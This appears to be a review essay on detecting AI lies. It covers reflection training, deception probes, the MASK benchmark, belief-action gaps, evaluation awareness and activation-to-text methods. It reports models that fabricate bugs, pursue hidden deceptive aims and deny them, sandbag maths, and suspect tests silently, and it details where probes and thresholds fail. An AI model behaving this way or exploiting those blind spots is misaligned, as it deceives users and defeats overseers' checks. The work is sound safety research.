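The preference study trained behaviour and tested reports. Counterfactual reflection training, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead trains what a model would say if interrupted and tests how it behaves without interruption. The J-space is the part of a model's activity that disposes it to say particular words. If the model reasons silently there, this training should also change its uninterrupted behaviour.

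The Anthropic team had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks, stopped each one at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs, guided by 20 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The team then removed the principles from the text and trained the model to predict only the words of the reflection, so it never practised the tasks themselves.

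Two tests ran without any interruption. The first used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code, and the model had to summarise progress. The second used 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees. Another model scored each response from 0 (open admission or disclosure) to 1 (clear deception).

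After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens while the model read the test prompts. To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the team removed the lens vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Model | Fabricated bug | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
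| Original, ethics vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethics vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, removing the vectors reversed most of the improvement and did not affect the original model. On the hidden aims, it reversed just over half, but it also made the original model more deceptive, so part of the reversal was unrelated to the training.

The Anthropic team takes this as evidence that a model uses the same representations to reason silently and to report. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the technique "very cool" but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because various other theories could have motivated it. Any training that makes a model write thoughtfully about honesty might make it more honest, and removing the representations of honesty could then undo the gain, whatever its cause.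 It would be useful to compare a model trained on the same reflections detached from the tasks. Both tests also measure what the model writes to a user, which resembles a reflection more than an action such as editing code does.

### Sharing as a product of training

In both experiments, training one kind of output changed another that the researchers had not trained. If the network kept completely separate copies of the information, this would happen only if the training happened to change both. The preference study shows most clearly that sharing isn't fixed, because the same network at first could choose well but not report, and later did both. Sharing seems to depend on whether training stores the information where the reporting machinery can use it.

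Reflection training is weaker evidence, because honesty is a broad tendency rather than a particular stored fact. It suggests that reports can influence behaviour, but nobody has shown influence in both directions for the same information in the same model. Researchers could test for this in the preference models by training them only to *state* new weights for Prometheus, then checking which hotels they choose. If the choices changed only in the accurate reporters, that would be strong evidence that only those models use one stored preference for both reporting and choosing.

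## What this means for detecting reports that diverge from beliefs

Suppose a coding agent runs a program's tests, three of them fail, and it tells the user that they all passed. A detector should flag this report because it contradicts something the agent knows. The internal representations the detector has to read depend on how the network gets from the test results to the report.

### What to read under each arrangement

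| Arrangement | What happens inside the agent | What a detector should read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | One state carries "three failed", and a later step turns it into "all passed" | That state, to compare it with the answer | If the agent misread the results, the state and the answer agree |
| Separate copies | One state carries "three failed" and makes the agent go on editing the faulty code, while another carries "all passed" and produces the answer | Both states, after finding out which one drives the editing | A probe on the reporting copy alone agrees with the false answer |
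| Shared store, separate selector | One store carries "three failed", and a selector picks what the user hopes to hear | The selector's setting | The setting may be the same when the agent is only writing fiction |
| Human simulator | The agent works with "three failed", while its reporter predicts what a user who sees a tidy summary would believe | The state the agent works with | A probe trained on users' labels may also predict what users believe |

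If a network uses the same representation for knowing and reporting, one good probe of it is enough to detect a report that diverges from the network's belief, because the divergence must arise between that representation and the output. When the representations are separate, a disagreement between probes of the two means little until researchers know which one drives action. In a coding agent, for example, they could change the representation used for knowing to "all tests passed" and see whether the agent stops editing.

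A human simulator also involves two states, but a probe that scores perfectly on runs that users can check may still be wrong on runs that nobody can check.

All four designs depend on lies having something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues point out that they may not. For example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without any internal state that represents "discovered attack". It finds each one through a separate search of possible moves. If a model's lies arose in the same way, a probe trained on some of them would not detect the rest.

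Researchers seldom know which arrangement a model has. Most deception probes learn from labelled examples of honest and dishonest text, so they could be detecting the stored fact, the selector or anything else that differs between the two groups.

### Probes for deception

The usual point of comparison is a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. It was trained on the beginnings of factual statements, each following an instruction to be honest or deceptive, so it may learn to detect the instruction (the aliasing problem again). The probe flags an answer if its average score over the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold, which should let it flag only 1% of harmless answers.

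The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at this rate of false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe classifies whole answers. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a set of role-plays from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie, including those that hide the user's gender. The detectors included their own "Did you lie?" probe and one that used the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. For both measures in the table, 0.5 is chance level.

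| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first two detectors had AUROCs of 0.75, meaning they usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Part of their failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests. A language model that read the lying models' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

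More varied training data seem to help. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the model's last statement is false. Most end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be true or false, in any combination, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the model lied earlier. Some of their probes also read many tokens and six layers at once.

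Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that used software tools, some of which had instructions to carry out a secret side task. With false alarms at 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than a language model that read the agent's actions did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The harmless steps included those that agents with the same secret instructions took before starting the side task, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the instructions. But the researchers set the thresholds on the same steps they tested, so false alarms could be more common in new settings.

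The harder test used eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Nothing in the conversation shows whether such a denial is false. The probes separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the models. The AUROCs were 81% and 83% on the two models that hide the user's gender, and 63% on the one that deliberately does badly at maths.

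These results are much better than the earlier ones, but a simpler method did about as well. It involves asking the model whether it responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without looking at the model's activations. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. In these models, information about the lie seems to affect the output probabilities even when it doesn't change which word the model outputs.

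A probe may miss some false reports because the model believes them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, whom the model treats normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" it has no such goal when serving free customers. If so, an auditor who asks in the wrong context could miss the goal even if the lie detector works correctly. The AUROC for the model that does badly at maths also rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

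Building a separate probe for each kind of deception has had uneven results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe built for a particular kind of deception was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

### Asking again without pressure

A belief can also be elicited from behaviour alone, by asking about it when the model has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* does this with more than 1,500 written examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. One prompt puts pressure on the model to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask about it neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A language model extracts the value from each answer. If $S$ is the statement under pressure, $B$ the consistent neutral answer and $T$ the truth, then

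$$S \neq B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{lie}, \qquad B \neq T \;\Rightarrow\; \text{inaccurate belief}$$

A model that gives a figure of 11.4% when asked neutrally but 5% in a press release has lied, while a model that gives 8% both times is mistaken but honest. The benchmark counts evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs separately.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Checking a model's answers against the facts would therefore have been a poor measure of its honesty.

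Smith and colleagues doubt that all of these false statements were lies. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who knew about a security breach. When the President asked whether everything was secure, the model said yes, but surrounded its answer with stage directions, as if writing a story. The facts in this kind of example come from the prompt, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark has no belief questions for such examples. Labeling these answers as lies therefore requires assuming that the model believes those facts.

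A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make the model drop that identity. If a prompt does change the model's belief, its answer under a neutral prompt is a poor guide to what it believes under the other one.

If a model has separate representations for reporting and for guiding its actions, both of the reports that MASK compares could come from the one used for reporting. If that representation is wrong, MASK records an honest mistake even though the one that guides the model's actions is right.

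### Comparing reports with actions

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds actions to the comparison between a model's internal representations and its reports. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move around a grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate how the model represented its position and whether it had the key, and they separately asked it questions about the same situation. They also used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each situation.

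They define the belief-action gap as the value lost by not taking the best action given the decoded belief:

$$R = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[V(s,a_{\text{taken}})]$$

Here $q$ is the probability of each situation $s$ according to the probes, and $V(s,a)$ is the inferred value of where action $a$ leads. Suppose $q$ is 80% for a situation where moving up is worth 5 and moving left is worth 1, and 20% for a situation where moving up is worth 0 and moving left is worth 5. Moving up is then worth 4.0 on average and moving left 1.8, so a model that moves left has a gap of 2.2.

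The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act immediately to 0.268 after it wrote out its reasoning. Its actions became more consistent with the decoded beliefs even though the probes became worse at locating it. However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, with four moves to choose from, so some of the measured gap probably comes from errors in those values.

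In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved into the wall. During reasoning, its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its reports about the situation stayed correct. The reports came from separate runs, in answer to questions, so the model may not have retrieved the same facts while choosing a move. These cases are not lies, because the reports were correct. A detector that inferred beliefs from actions alone would wrongly indicate that the model did not know about the wall.

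It was also hard to identify the internal state that controlled the move. Okcu and colleagues could use the last 12 tokens of reasoning to predict how settled the model's choice was. But steering at those tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole state there with one from another decision produced it in 20.8%. When they added a sentence recommending the model's second choice to the reasoning, the model switched to that choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how settled the first choice was. The information that controls the move may be spread over more of the text than the researchers edited. A detector for separate copies depends on finding the state that controls action, which may be difficult even in a simple game.

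### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what models represent about being tested with what they say about it. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt described ordinary use and the other described a test. In all six open models they studied, this direction separated MASK prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

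The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model scored their outputs from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The correlation between this score and the probe's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

This looks like a state that the models don't report, but the low correlation is weak evidence for that. All the prompts in this comparison came from MASK, so every one was a test, and almost every output had the same score, which left little variation for the probe to predict. MASK prompts also differ from users' messages in topic and style, and Noël's results show how much such directions depend on wording.

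Steering is more informative. Pushing activations towards the test side of the direction raised the average score by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four steered models. The direction can therefore affect a model's reports about being tested, but this does not show that the model normally has an unreported belief that it is being tested.

### Turning activations into text

A probe only answers the question its designers chose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces open-ended descriptions instead. It adapts two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $V(h)$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the difference

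$$\left\| h - R(V(h)) \right\|^2$$

where $R$ is the rebuilding step. This needs no labels, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation means.

In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. In another experiment, auditors investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. They identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with these descriptions and in fewer than 3% without them.

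The main objection is that a description of a model's activations may not come from anything the model has worked out. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama, the better method answered 64% correctly from activations, the same as a model that saw only the original text. On another model, the text alone did better, 68% to 61%. The describing model could have recovered the text from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew rather than what the model under study knew.

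In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. Access to the text therefore cannot fully explain the descriptions' success. But the model that wrote the descriptions was a copy of Qwen with further training, so it might have inferred some of these facts itself.

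Bazzani and Mossing's other tests are closer to lie detection. In one, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen answered that one wrongly, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. They also asked a judge to work this out from a description of the activation. Performance stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. In a second test, Qwen invented results when a tool was broken, and some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". An auditor would want this kind of evidence, but the results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method.

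Reconstructing an activation is also an imperfect goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without explaining it. For example, a description that repeated the prompt word for word might allow a good reconstruction but reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. A version trained on the whole range of activations that fit a description kept the improvement in prediction and limited the unsupported details.

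These descriptions can suggest what to test, but they cannot show by themselves that a state drives the model's actions. Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

### From an alarm to a response

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 1 report in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest reports. Out of 100,000 reports:

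| | Reports | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 95 |
| Honest reports | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged reports, or 8.7%, are lies. For half the flagged reports to be lies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With the Bird Labs model's detection rate of 94% and false-alarm rate of 2%, only 4.5% of flagged reports would be lies.

The arithmetic is different for an audit of one model. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a denial is a lie or honest, and the first detector does not flag it. The chance that it is a lie falls to

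$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.99} \approx 4.8\%$$

This just meets the 95% standard that Cooney and colleagues mention for safety arguments. With the corrected catch rate of 73.2% for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the remaining chance would be 21%. Both figures hold only if the detector works as well on the audited model as on the models used to test it, and the results on models trained to lie show that it may not.

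A second check would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. If an equally good detector made independent errors, applying it to the 1,094 flagged reports would leave about 90 lies and 10 false alarms. Two probes on the same activations are unlikely to be that independent, so checking the facts or asking the model again in a new context is probably better.

Such checks also help to separate lies from other false reports. In the coding example, the agent may have misread the test results and sincerely reported that they all passed. If so, it will probably give the same answer when asked neutrally and act consistently with it. It needs better information or more training on reading results, and honesty training would not fix the error. Models can also be wrong about themselves. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have certain hidden behaviours on 17.5–20%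 of questions about them, although nobody had trained it to have them.

If the agent failed to retrieve the results, rewording the question or having the agent check the test log before it reports may produce the right answer.

The agent is more likely to be lying if it gives the right answer when asked neutrally, or keeps fixing the failed tests while telling the user that they passed. People should then distrust its other reports in similar situations and look for the instruction or training that led it to lie.

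If the agent has separate copies of the information, an error in the copy used for reporting could produce the same mismatch between its repairs and its report without a lie. Suppose researchers have an intervention that reliably makes the agent answer honestly in cases where it is known to lie. Using that intervention here should correct the report if the agent is lying, but leave it unchanged if the reporting copy is wrong.
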